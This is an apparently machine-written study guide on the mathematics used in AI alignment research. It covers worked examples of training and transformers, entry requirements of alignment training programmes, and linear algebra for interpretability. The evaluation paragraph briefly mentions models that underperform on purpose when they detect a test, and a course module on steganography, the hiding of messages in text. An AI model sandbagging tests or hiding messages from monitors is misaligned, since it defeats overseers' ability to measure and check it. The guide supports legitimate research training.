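# Mathematics for AI alignment self-study: how much each kind of work needs, and how to learn it

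## What mathematics an alignment researcher meets, and in which kinds of work

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing so as they grow more capable. Most of the systems they study are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions containing adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets. Their everyday mathematics therefore comes from machine learning. Linear algebra deals with lists and tables of numbers, probability with uncertain quantities, and calculus with rates of change. Optimisation, which builds on calculus, is the search for the setting that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible. Some theoretical work also uses mathematical logic, game theory and the theory of computation.

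People who teach themselves the field usually ask how well they must know this mathematics before they can contribute. There is no single answer, because alignment research includes several kinds of work with different methods, and training programmes differ widely in what they ask for. People also mean different things by "knowing" linear algebra, or by a project "requiring" it.

### The strands of alignment research

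Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a trained model. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to find the computation that each part of the model performs. Others examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output, for patterns that correspond to concepts such as refusal or deception. Both kinds of work involve vectors and matrices, so researchers mostly use linear algebra.

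Training with feedback changes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that all the leading labs use RLHF because "helpful" is hard to define formally, but people can rate answers for helpfulness. Researchers who work on this kind of training need probability and optimisation.

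Evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do on a set of tasks. An evaluator might measure whether a model can carry out a long software project, or whether it underperforms on purpose when it detects a test. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* notes that evaluators usually draw a few samples from a vast space of possible behaviour. They need statistics to judge how far to trust a score from such a sample.

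Learning theory is the study of why training produces one model and not another. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, starts from the fact that training data determine a model's behaviour only on the inputs they contain. Infinitely many functions agree on those inputs but differ elsewhere. With a theory that predicted which of these functions a given training run would find, researchers could anticipate when a model would behave well in training but badly in use. Researchers in this area need to know probability and calculus well enough to prove theorems.

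Researchers in the theory of agents, often called agent foundations, look for exact definitions of concepts such as agency, decision and abstraction, hoping that plans for aligning very capable systems can be based on them. Their tools include logic, decision theory and probability, and much of the work involves no experiments on models.

These strands differ greatly in size. The *Shallow review* estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on adjusting models through their outputs, mostly in the labs' own teams. For the year, it lists 44 research outputs under sparse coding, a single family of interpretability techniques, and 10 under agent foundations. The counts are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and a commenter speaking for one company said that three titles in the company's entry matched no real paper. Still, a newcomer who picks a strand by the number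 of open projects is more likely to need linear algebra and statistics than set theory.

The strands overlap. UK AISI listed the research areas for its Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, near the theoretical end, covers work on formal guarantees and impossibility results for schemes in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Probability is used across the whole range. Evaluators use it to put error bars on scores, and UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* includes the problem of estimating how likely a dangerous behaviour is when it is too rare to observe directly.

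### The basic objects

A function is a rule that gives one output for each input. Squaring is a function, and so is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a set of probabilities.

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, such as (1, 2). The number of entries is its dimension. One can picture a vector as a point in space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Language models represent words and concepts as vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, explains that the distance between two words' points can represent the difference in their meaning.

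To take the dot product of two vectors, one multiplies their matching entries and adds the results, so (1, 2) · (3, 4) = 3 + 8 = 11. The dot product is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction and zero when they are perpendicular. It can also be used to add up weighted evidence. In a draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) classify a film review by six features, including its number of positive words (three) and negative words (two). Each positive word has a weight of 2.5 and each negative word −5.0. The dot product of all six features and their weights, plus a small constant, is 0.833, which the classifier converts into a 70 per cent probability that the review is favourable.

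A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying a matrix by a vector means taking the dot product of each row with the vector, so the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1) turns (1, 2) into (2, 3). A matrix is a compact way to write a function from vectors to vectors. Multiplying two matrices gives a single matrix that has the same effect as applying one and then the other, and the order usually matters. Each entry of the product is the dot product of a row of the left matrix with a column of the right one.

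The derivative of a function is the rate at which its output changes when its input changes slightly. For f(w) = w², the derivative at w = 3 is 6, so raising w by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.06. A function with many inputs has one such rate for each input, and the vector of these rates is its gradient. The gradient points in the direction in which the function rises fastest.

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance, such as the roll of a die or the score of a model on a randomly chosen task. Its expectation is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. For a fair die that is 3.5.

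The natural logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise e (about 2.718) to get that number. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and numbers between 0 and 1 have negative logarithms. The property machine learning relies on most is that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Heintz (2026), in lecture slides on language models, uses it to turn the probability of a whole training set, a product of many numbers no greater than 1, into a sum. If a model gives each of 1,000 words a probability of 0.1, the product is 10 to the power −1000, which is too small for a computer's ordinary number format, but the computer can easily store its logarithm, about −2,303.

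### One training step, operation by operation

Training a neural network means repeating a short cycle, often millions of times, and the cycle uses all three branches. A classifier with two inputs and two classes is small enough to check by hand. Let the input be x = (1, 2), let the first class be correct, and let the weights W be the identity matrix, which has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and leaves any vector unchanged.

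The classifier first computes a score for each class by multiplying the matrix by the input. This is linear algebra:

s = Wx = (1, 2)

Scores can be any numbers, so the next operation converts them into probabilities. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

Here exp(1) ≈ 2.718 and exp(2) ≈ 7.389, which add up to 10.107, so the probabilities are about 0.269 and 0.731. This operation belongs to probability because it produces a distribution, which is a set of positive numbers that sum to 1. The classifier currently gives the wrong class the higher probability.

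The third operation measures how wrong it is. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class:

L = −ln 0.269 ≈ 1.31

If a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 1, its loss is 0, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Minimising the loss over a data set also involves probability, because it is the same as choosing the weights that make the correct answers most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation. In practice, researchers minimise the average loss over many examples, which estimates the expected loss.

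Researchers use calculus to work out how to reduce the loss. For softmax followed by cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the scores is the probabilities minus the right answer, written as (1, 0) when the first of two options is correct.

(0.269 − 1, 0.731 − 0) = (−0.731, 0.731)

The negative first entry means that a higher first score would lower the loss. Training can change the scores only by changing the weights. The chain rule of calculus gives the derivative for each weight, which is the derivative for its score times the input that the weight multiplies. The gradient for the weights is therefore a matrix with rows (−0.731, −1.462) and (0.731, 1.462). In a network with many layers, backpropagation applies the same rule from the last layer back to the first.

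The last operation is optimisation. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights have rows (1.073, 0.146) and (−0.073, 0.854). The same input now gets scores of about 1.366 and 1.634, the correct class gets a probability of 0.433, and the loss falls to about 0.84.

The gradient alone would have predicted a fall of 0.53, slightly more than the true 0.48, because the slope flattens along the way. A gradient describes a function exactly only at a single point, so training proceeds in small steps. Jurafsky and Martin work through a similar step that makes a good exercise. Their classifier has inputs of 3 and 2, a correct answer of 1, and two weights and a constant that all start at 0. The gradient is (−1.5, −1.0, −0.5), so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to 0.15 and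 0.1 and the constant to 0.05.

### The transformer

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). This is classification again, with one class for each token in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin call the transformer "the standard architecture for building large language models", and most alignment experiments study transformers.

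A transformer first replaces each token with a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector at each position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* pictures it as a line running from the input token to the final scores, with the layers attached along it.

Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward network, which processes each position separately. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) show how attention works for the third token of a text. The model multiplies the tokens' vectors by learned matrices, then takes the dot product of the third token's vector with its own vector and with those of the two tokens before it. It divides the results by the square root of the vectors' dimension, to keep them from growing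 too large, and applies softmax. Suppose the dot products are 4, 2 and 0 and the dimension is 4. Dividing by 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The third position then receives an average of information from the three tokens, weighted in those proportions.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Developers train the whole model with the cross-entropy loss and gradient descent, as in the two-class example, but with far more weights. Jurafsky and Martin say current models have from under a billion to many trillions. They describe four stages of training, in which the model learns to predict text, then to follow instructions, then to match human preferences, and finally to reason through problems with checkable answers. In alignment,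 training with feedback centres on the third stage.

### What "prerequisite" can mean

Advice about prerequisites often mixes three different claims. One is that a person cannot start without knowing the topic. For example, someone who cannot multiply matrices cannot follow a transformer's code. Lists of such requirements tend to be short. In their 2026 edition, Jurafsky and Martin assume that readers know basic probability, vectors and matrices, linear independence, matrix rank and Python programming. They do not assume calculus, and they explain derivatives and gradients where they first use them.

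Another claim is that a topic makes later learning faster or deeper. A study guide from the University of Alicante says students can move on to later chapters without understanding how to derive the gradient of the loss, but strongly recommends that they eventually learn how. Someone who mistakes such advice for an entry requirement may spend months on material that would have been easier to learn later, when they had a use for it in mind.

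A programme that cannot watch its applicants do research has to judge them by other evidence. A hard mathematics course or a competition medal may therefore count in an applicant's favour because of what it suggests about the person, even if the work never uses the mathematics.

Universities have the same difficulty. In *Math for AI* (2026), the Computing Research Association, an American body for academic computing, reports that students in many AI programmes take four or five mathematics courses, often before any core AI course. It says this could deter promising students, and proposes shorter modules, taught separately or within AI courses. The proposal is the consensus opinion of 22 experienced workshop participants, who did not measure how many students the long sequence deters.

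The topics themselves also depend on the strand. RAISE, a project that built online courses in AI safety and has since closed, drew up a prerequisites course on logic and proof, set theory and computability theory. That is a sensible start for the theory of agents, but a student who took the course to prepare for interpretability work would have learned none of the operations in the training step above.

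### Four levels of knowledge

A person can know a topic at four levels: recognise it, use it, derive results with it, or prove new results about it. The gradient is one topic where these levels are far apart.

A reader who recognises a gradient knows that ∇L in a paper stands for the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. A reader at this level can follow the argument of most empirical papers without checking the algebra.

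Using it means computing (−0.731, 0.731) from the probabilities, or having a program do so and noticing when the result has the wrong sign or shape. Most experimental work is done at this level, and software does the differentiation.

Deriving the formula means getting it from the definitions. In the two-class example, the loss is L = −s₁ + ln(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)). Its derivative with respect to s₁ is −1 + exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)), which is p₁ − 1, and its derivative with respect to s₂ is p₂. Together these are the probabilities minus the right answer. A researcher who changes the loss function needs this skill because the textbook formula no longer applies.

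Proving means establishing something that nobody has shown before. UK AISI's learning theory agenda, for instance, includes the questions of how fast a model forgets its safety constraints under further training and whether mathematical analysis can give an upper bound on that rate. Such work takes mathematical maturity, which is the ability to read unfamiliar definitions, follow and write proofs, and notice when an argument fails. The phrase can also mean less. In the prerequisites for one Brown University course, it means only the ability to do short proofs.

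A researcher usually needs different levels for different topics. An interpretability researcher may have to derive results in linear algebra but only recognise a confidence interval, while the reverse can be true for an evaluator. For degree programmes, the Computing Research Association similarly distinguishes foundational topics that students should meet more than once, topics to cover once in depth, and topics where some familiarity is enough. It declined to assign topics to these groups because programmes have different goals.

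## What training programmes ask of applicants in mathematics

Alignment training programmes' entry requirements for 2025 and 2026 range from no stated mathematics requirement to a record of proving original theorems. Most of the difference depends on the strand of work. Programmes for engineers and experimenters look for applicants who can use mathematics in code, while theory programmes look for applicants who can derive results or prove new ones.

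### Engineering and experimental work

MATS, a nonprofit that pairs fellows with mentors from AI companies and research groups, specified no mathematics in its general call for autumn 2026. It welcomed technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they could show strong reasoning and research potential. The mathematics required depends on the mentor, and some theory mentors ask for a great deal. LASR Labs, which runs an empirical research programme, set no specific experience requirements for its winter 2027 round. Its past participants include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics. Neither programme's general requirements correspond to one of the four levels.

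ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a four- to five-week London bootcamp in machine learning for AI safety, states a minimum for mathematics. For its ninth run, in October and November 2026, the organisers looked for people who code well in Python and have "some knowledge" of linear algebra, calculus and probability. Applicants filled in a form, took a coding assessment and had an interview. The announcement mentions no separate mathematics test.

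A few weeks before the programme starts, ARENA sends participants about eight hours of reading and exercises on PyTorch (a library for building neural networks), einops (a tool for rearranging arrays of numbers) and some linear algebra. The material is a refresher for people the organisers have already selected. Someone new to linear algebra would need more than eight hours to prepare.

ARENA's timetable shows more clearly what participants need "some knowledge" for. An optional first week covers backpropagation and gradient descent. In the next week, participants build a small language model and study linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) and steering vectors (directions added to the activations to change the model's behaviour). They then spend a week on reinforcement learning, a week on evaluation and a week on a project. Participants spend most of this time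 writing code in pairs, so their work is at the second level (use).

The people who get in usually have more formal education than the requirements suggest. ARENA reported 571 applications for its eighth run, in May and June 2026; 27 people started the course and 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 held or were pursuing doctorates, eight were at master's level and six at bachelor's level. Their fields included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and only four had worked as professional software engineers for over a year. The organisers had about 20 applicants for each place and selected mainly for likelihood of going into AI safety and for technical aptitude, especially in Python, so these figures do not mean that the exercises need doctoral mathematics.

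ARENA also asked participants to rate their own skills out of ten before and after the course. The average rating rose from 5.7 to 8.0 for neural network fundamentals, and from 6.6 to 9.2 for confidence in building a simple transformer. Participants guessed that they would have needed about 9.6 weeks to learn the five weeks' content on their own. One valued the structure and motivation more than the speed. Someone studying alone could use 9.6 weeks as a rough guide, but the people who guessed it had passed a coding test and then had teachers.

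Even an organisation whose research is highly mathematical may require little mathematics from its engineers. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn, to alignment. When it advertised for a research engineer in 2025, it asked for a bachelor's degree in physics, mathematics, computer science or machine learning, a strong background in software engineering, and experience with machine learning software, but not in-depth knowledge of singular learning theory. The engineer would turn the theorists' ideas into working tools and run experiments on models with up to about 100 billion parameters. Candidates did a paid four-hour assessment, followed by a call and a technical interview. The assessment was designed to resemble the work, so it tested what the job needs more directly than a list of university courses would.

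### Courses in the mathematics of alignment

Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, runs a full-time course called the Intensive, which normally lasts four weeks. Iliad compares it to ARENA, but with "more math and less coding". The April 2026 course had 20 one-day modules, with about six and a half hours of learning a day. The modules covered five areas: alignment in general, learning, interpretability, agency, and safety guarantees and their limits.

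Iliad has since published the course materials, including exercises with solutions. The general prerequisites are deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory, and some theoretical computer science. The organisers add that mathematical maturity is very valuable. Each module also has its own prerequisites, and the module summaries indicate where the general topics come in:

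- **Linear algebra** appears in the interpretability cluster, in work on probes, steering vectors and the directions in which a model represents concepts.
- **Calculus** is the basis of influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more.
- **Probability** runs through the day on computational mechanics. Students work with hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence of observations produced by a state that the observer cannot see.
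- **Information theory** comes up in the day on steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text. Students study a proof that perfect hiding requires H(M) ≤ H(K), where H measures uncertainty in bits, M is the message and K is a secret key. Ten random bits of message therefore need a key with at least ten random bits.
- **Theoretical computer science** is needed for debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge. Students prove that an idealised debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

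The general list does not include logic, though the day on agent foundations covers Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

On the day devoted to reinforcement learning, students can choose between using the mathematics and deriving it. Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards. One of its basic quantities is the value of a state, meaning the total reward the system can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a system receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The value V is the reward now plus 0.9 times the value one step later, which is again V:

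V = 1 + 0.9V

This is the simplest case of the Bellman equation, and its solution is V = 10. Students in the empirical stream, which follows the first day of ARENA's material on the subject, write programs that find such values by repeated updating. A program that starts from a guess of 0 gets 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and slowly approaches 10.

Students in the theory stream prove that methods of this kind reach the right answer. In the one-state example the proof is short. The guesses miss by 10, then 9, then 8.1, so every update multiplies the error by 0.9, and the error shrinks towards zero. When there are many states, the values form a vector v, the rewards a vector r, and the probabilities of moving between states a matrix P. The equation becomes v = r + 0.9Pv, and linear algebra gives the solution:

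v = (I − 0.9P)⁻¹ r

Here I is the identity matrix, and the exponent −1 means the inverse, the matrix that undoes multiplication by the original. A student who can derive this formula from the definition of value is working at the third level, which Iliad expects of its students on many days of the course.

For the spring courses, Iliad looked mainly for mathematical expertise, which it said typically comes from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. It also considered research experience, general competence and motivation. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), which covers the programmes from August to November, mentions only "estimated mathematical strength". An applicant's comment there indicates that the form asks about difficult mathematical concepts applicants have encountered. Iliad interviews applicants after they submit the form.

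In April the bar was lower than this description might suggest. The cohort had 16 people, from 40 applicants. A student who was not majoring in mathematics asked whether two calculus courses, a probability course, and self-taught linear algebra and real analysis (in which students prove the theorems that calculus courses use) would be enough. An organiser replied that this person would probably have got into the April cohort, but could not say how the bar would change. This is one organiser's guess about one person, but it suggests that a few undergraduate subjects, including one built on proofs, could be enough without a mathematics degree.

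The Fields Institute's Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course on mathematics for AI safety has no formal prerequisites, but a student would probably need the third level to follow much of it and might need the fourth for a theoretical project. Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto teaches it in autumn 2026, in person and online, with room for 60 students. The course draws on statistics and probability, learning theory, geometry, optimisation, game theory and logic, and its suggested reading includes Iliad's curriculum. Students spend ten weeks on topics from the theory of deep learning to decision theory, and two weeks presenting projects. They are graded on the project, in which they should aim for a novel contribution to the field.

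### Research in theory

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supervises mainly theoretical projects within MATS. MATS's listing for the stream, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, sets much higher requirements than the general call. Fellows must have mathematical maturity and a background in mathematics, physics or computer science "at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university". Experience of machine learning engineering and a background in machine learning theory are optional. In another listing for the stream, MATS asks more narrowly for the level of a strong undergraduate mathematics major, and requires fellows to be able to do productive research before anyone has stated the problem formally.

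ARC wants to explain the behaviour of neural networks by working from their internal structure. One kind of project develops ways to estimate a network's average output without running it on many random inputs. A single unit that replaces negative inputs with 0 makes a simple example. If its input x follows the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculus gives its average output exactly:

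E[max(0, x)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

An average of 100 random samples would typically miss the formula's value for one unit by about 0.06. Large networks have no such simple formula, so fellows may design estimation algorithms or look for counterexamples to proposed ones. An undergraduate can derive the formula for one unit, but a good new algorithm for a whole network would be a research result. ARC therefore asks applicants for the third level and expects fellows to work at the fourth. The branch of mathematics seems to matter less, as the stream's mentors include researchers with backgrounds in set theory, computational complexity and statistical physics.

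Iliad also runs a Fellowship, a mentored research programme that is more selective than the Intensive. Competitive candidates for the summer 2026 cohort were doctoral or postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, physics or a related field, or people with equivalent experience. The organisers did not require a PhD, and said that strong work in the Intensive could lead to a place in the Fellowship.

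Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, offered a ten-week fellowship in 2026 to people based in the UK. It expected applicants to be ready to start research at the level of graduate mathematics. Undergraduates could apply, but those Dovetail had met at this level had all learned more than a science degree teaches. Fellows prove theorems about the concepts they formalise. The group mostly uses probability, information theory, the theory of dynamical systems (which change over time by fixed rules) and measure theory (the rigorous basis of probability). It wanted mathematical maturity, and considered no particular knowledge essential because nobody is an expert in agent foundations. Dovetail interviewed applicants twice, then paid them £200 to spend six to ten hours writing a research proposal.

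Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a research agenda on the mathematical theory of learning agents, required the most mathematics of applicants. To work with her in a 2026 summer fellowship, they needed a strong background in mathematics and experience proving non-trivial original theorems. Knowing the fields on her reading list was only a bonus. Her typical applicant is a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher, although she does not require credentials. She expects applicants to have already worked at the fourth level, while Dovetail requires only that they be ready to do so.

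### What the requirements are evidence of

An entry requirement can exceed what the work needs, because organisers with few places must turn away people who could do the work. Iliad's organisers warned that the Intensive might become more competitive after April. If it did, applicants would need stronger mathematics to get in, even though the exercises would be no harder. Adding places could lower the requirement. Iliad (2026) later added three Fellowship cohorts to start between October and December, citing short timelines and the number and quality of its applicants.

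How much mathematics a programme requires is also a poor guide to how hard it is to get into. ARENA requires less than Iliad, but under 5 per cent of applicants to its eighth run started the programme, while 40 per cent of Iliad's April applicants joined the cohort. Different people apply to the two programmes, so these percentages do not give any one person's chances. They suggest, though, that someone who does not get into ARENA should not assume the cause was too little mathematics.

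Mentors may also choose applicants with work after the programme in mind. Kosoy's fellows typically explain an existing idea more fully or rigorously, and may prove some basic results. This seems to require less than a record of original theorems, but exceptional fellows could go on to a paid research post. ARC similarly wants fellows who might join its staff by September 2027.

Stated requirements can also understate the preparation needed. Dovetail treats no particular topic as essential, but says people take roughly six weeks (more than half of the fellowship) to learn enough agent foundations to see how the concepts relate to its research problems.

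All these requirements are the organisers' judgements. To test them, organisers would have to record how much mathematics participants knew on arrival and compare it with the quality of their later work. Even then, organisers who admit only strong mathematicians could not see how weaker ones would have done. ARENA and Iliad publish their teaching materials, so people studying alone can judge their own preparation better by attempting a day's exercises and noting where they get stuck than by relying on the stated requirements.

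| Programme | Strand | Mathematics asked for | Level on entry | How organisers check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, general call | All | None named | Depends on the mentor | Evidence of reasoning and research potential |
| ARENA | Interpretability, training, evaluation | Some linear algebra, calculus and probability | Use | Form, coding assessment, interview |
| Timaeus, research engineer | Learning theory and interpretability | Relevant bachelor's degree | Use | Paid four-hour assessment, interviews |
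| Fields Institute course | All, from the mathematical side | No formal prerequisites | None set; derive, in practice | No entry test; graded project |
| Iliad Intensive | All, with emphasis on theory | Typically a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science | Derive | Form, interview |
| MATS, ARC stream | Theory of interpretability | Level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university | Derive | Listing names no test |
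| Iliad Fellowship | Applied mathematics for alignment | Doctoral level or equal experience | Prove | Form, interview |
| Dovetail | Theory of agents | Readiness for research in graduate mathematics | Ready to prove | Two interviews, paid proposal |
| Vanessa Kosoy's mentorship | Learning theory and theory of agents | Experience of proving original theorems | Prove | Research record, ideally with a publication or preprint |

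## Linear algebra for interpretability

Training programmes usually ask for "linear algebra" without saying which parts. Nanda and Smith published a more specific list for interpretability in late 2022, in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*. They want learners to understand four things deeply: what a basis is, what a change of basis does, that a vector space need not have a preferred basis, and that a matrix is a linear map. They list singular value decomposition, orthogonal matrices and eigenvectors as useful extras. The list reflects their experience, and Neel Nanda is an interpretability researcher who mentors newcomers.

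The four core items are a good match for what interpretability methods compute. Orthogonal matrices and singular value decomposition come up often enough to belong in the core, while eigenvectors matter less. The list omits rank and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, both of which readers need to know for many papers.

### A space with no preferred axes

A basis is a set of vectors that can be scaled and added to make every vector in a space, each in exactly one way. Ordinary coordinates use the basis (1, 0) and (0, 1). Changing the basis changes a vector's coordinates but not the vector itself. For example, the vector (3, 1) has coordinates 2 and 1 in the basis (1, 1) and (1, −1), because 2(1, 1) + 1(1, −1) = (3, 1).

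A linear map is a function f that preserves addition and scaling, so f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = cf(x). Its values on the basis vectors determine its value on every other vector, and they form the columns of its matrix. The same map usually has a different matrix in a different basis.

These ideas matter because of the residual stream, the running sum that every layer of a transformer adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from the stream and writing to it. A layer reads by multiplying the stream's vector x by a matrix, and writes by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream.

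Suppose someone rotates the whole stream with a matrix R, so that x becomes Rx. They also replace every reading matrix W with WR⁻¹ and every writing matrix W with RW. Each layer now reads

WR⁻¹Rx = Wx

which is what it read before. In two dimensions, let x be (3, 1) and let a layer read it with the vector (1, 0), which gives 3. A quarter turn changes x to (−1, 3) and the reading vector to (0, 1), and the dot product is still 3. The model predicts the same tokens, although every number in the stream has changed.

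Researchers say that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because nothing in the architecture makes its coordinates more meaningful than other directions. They therefore look for meaningful directions instead of coordinates. The feedforward networks, by contrast, apply a non-linear function to each number separately, which gives the individual numbers, called neurons, a special status.

The symmetry argument describes what the architecture permits, but training can still favour some axes. In trained models, some coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied this effect in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates. When they rotated a finished model, its loss barely changed, so its predictions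 did not depend on the axes. They also trained a model whose layers worked in a rotated basis. It learned equally well, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream but remained inside the layers. They tentatively attribute the effect to the Adam optimiser, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's update separately.

Rotations are a special kind of change of basis because they preserve lengths and angles. Matrices with this property are called orthogonal. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a dot product of 0, and any rotation leaves it at 0. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) sends them to (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose dot product is 1. In a comment under Nanda and Smith's list, Nanda explains that the difference matters because a layer reads a feature by projecting the stream onto one direction, which discards everything perpendicular to it. Unlike a rotation,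 an arbitrary change of basis may not keep perpendicular directions perpendicular.

Researchers also compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. An arbitrary change of basis can change the cosine similarities, even though the model is the same.

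### Probes and steering vectors

To test whether a text is happy, a linear probe takes the dot product of an activation x with a vector of weights w, and answers yes if the result is above a threshold t:

w · x > t

One simple way to choose w is to subtract the average activation on sad texts from the average on happy ones. Suppose activations have only three entries, and two happy texts give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), while two sad texts give (0, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 1).

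- The happy mean is (3, 1, 1).
- The sad mean is (1, 2, 1).
- The difference is w = (2, −1, 0).

The happy mean scores 5 against this vector and the sad mean scores 0, so a natural threshold is halfway, at 2.5. The happy texts score 3 and 7, and the sad ones score −1 and 1, so the probe classifies all four correctly. A new activation of (3, 2, 5) scores 6 − 2 + 0 = 4, so the probe classifies it as happy. The large third entry has no effect, because it lies in a direction perpendicular to w.

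The same vector can be used as a steering vector. Adding it to the sad activation (0, 1, 1) gives (2, 0, 1), which scores 4 and is on the happy side. Adding w raises any activation's score by w · w = 5, and adding half of w raises it by 2.5.

*How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (Nanda, 2025) includes a steering exercise on GPT-2 Small, a language model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The learner collects 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, takes the difference between their mean activations at a middle layer, adds it to the residual stream, and has another model rate the output for happiness. Nanda lists linear probes among the techniques a beginner should be able to code, and steering vectors as nice to have.

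Linear algebra also explains why a probe's perfect fit to its training data can be meaningless. In d dimensions, a linear probe can separate d + 1 points under any labeling, unless the points all lie in a flat subspace of fewer dimensions. The four activations above do not lie in one plane, so a probe could have fitted them even with random labels. With 64 prompts in 768 dimensions, a perfect fit is almost guaranteed. Only the score on new prompts is informative, and even a high score there does not show that the model uses the probe's direction. Steering tests that more directly by changing the activation and measuring the effect on the output.

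### Attention heads as products of matrices

Each attention layer contains several heads that move information in parallel. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, with 64 dimensions each. A head multiplies the vector at a source position by a value matrix W_V, which turns 768 numbers into 64. It then multiplies those 64 numbers by an output matrix W_O, which turns them back into 768, and adds the result to the stream at the destination position.

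The combined effect is multiplication by the single matrix W_O W_V. Researchers use this product for analysis, but software keeps the two factors separate because computing with the product would be very inefficient. The product has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, compared with 98,304 in the two factors together. Its rank, the number of independent directions in its outputs, is at most 64, because everything the head moves passes through 64 numbers. The product therefore maps at least 704 of the 768 input dimensions to zero.

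For example, a one-dimensional head in a three-dimensional stream might have the row (1, 0, 1) as W_V and the column (2, 1, 0) as W_O. Their product W_O W_V has rows (2, 0, 2), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). For the input (3, 5, 1), W_V gives 3 + 1 = 4, so the output is 4 × (2, 1, 0) = (8, 4, 0). Every possible output is a multiple of (2, 1, 0), and the input (1, 7, −1) gives (0, 0, 0).

A separate pair of matrices decides which positions the information comes from. For a destination vector x and a source vector y, the head computes the score

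xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. This matrix also has rank at most 64. As Elhage and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper, the head's choice of source is separable from what it copies. If one records the attention weights on a text and holds them fixed, the rest of a transformer made only of attention layers becomes a linear function of its input, apart from the normalisation steps. Such a function is much easier to study than the full model.

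Interpretability researchers also use matrix products to connect layers. Suppose an early attention head writes the vector (2, 1, 0). A later head that reads with (1, −2, 0) gets a dot product of 0 and picks up nothing from the early head, while one that reads with (1, 0, 1) gets 2. Real heads read and write with whole matrices, so multiplying the later layer's reading matrix by the earlier layer's writing matrix gives the strength of the connection between them. This is the practical reason to think of a matrix as a map you can chain with others rather than as a table of numbers.

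### What singular values and eigenvalues reveal

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretching along perpendicular axes and another rotation, where "rotation" can include a reflection. Interpretability researchers usually think of it as a sum:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix. It measures how much of the input lies along vᵢ, multiplies that amount by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. The vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the uᵢ.

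The one-dimensional head above has a single term, which reads along (1, 0, 1)/√2, writes along (2, 1, 0)/√5 and has a singular value of √2 × √5 ≈ 3.16. A head with 64 dimensions has up to 64 terms, which researchers sort from the largest singular value to the smallest. Keeping only the first k terms gives the closest rank-k approximation to the full matrix.

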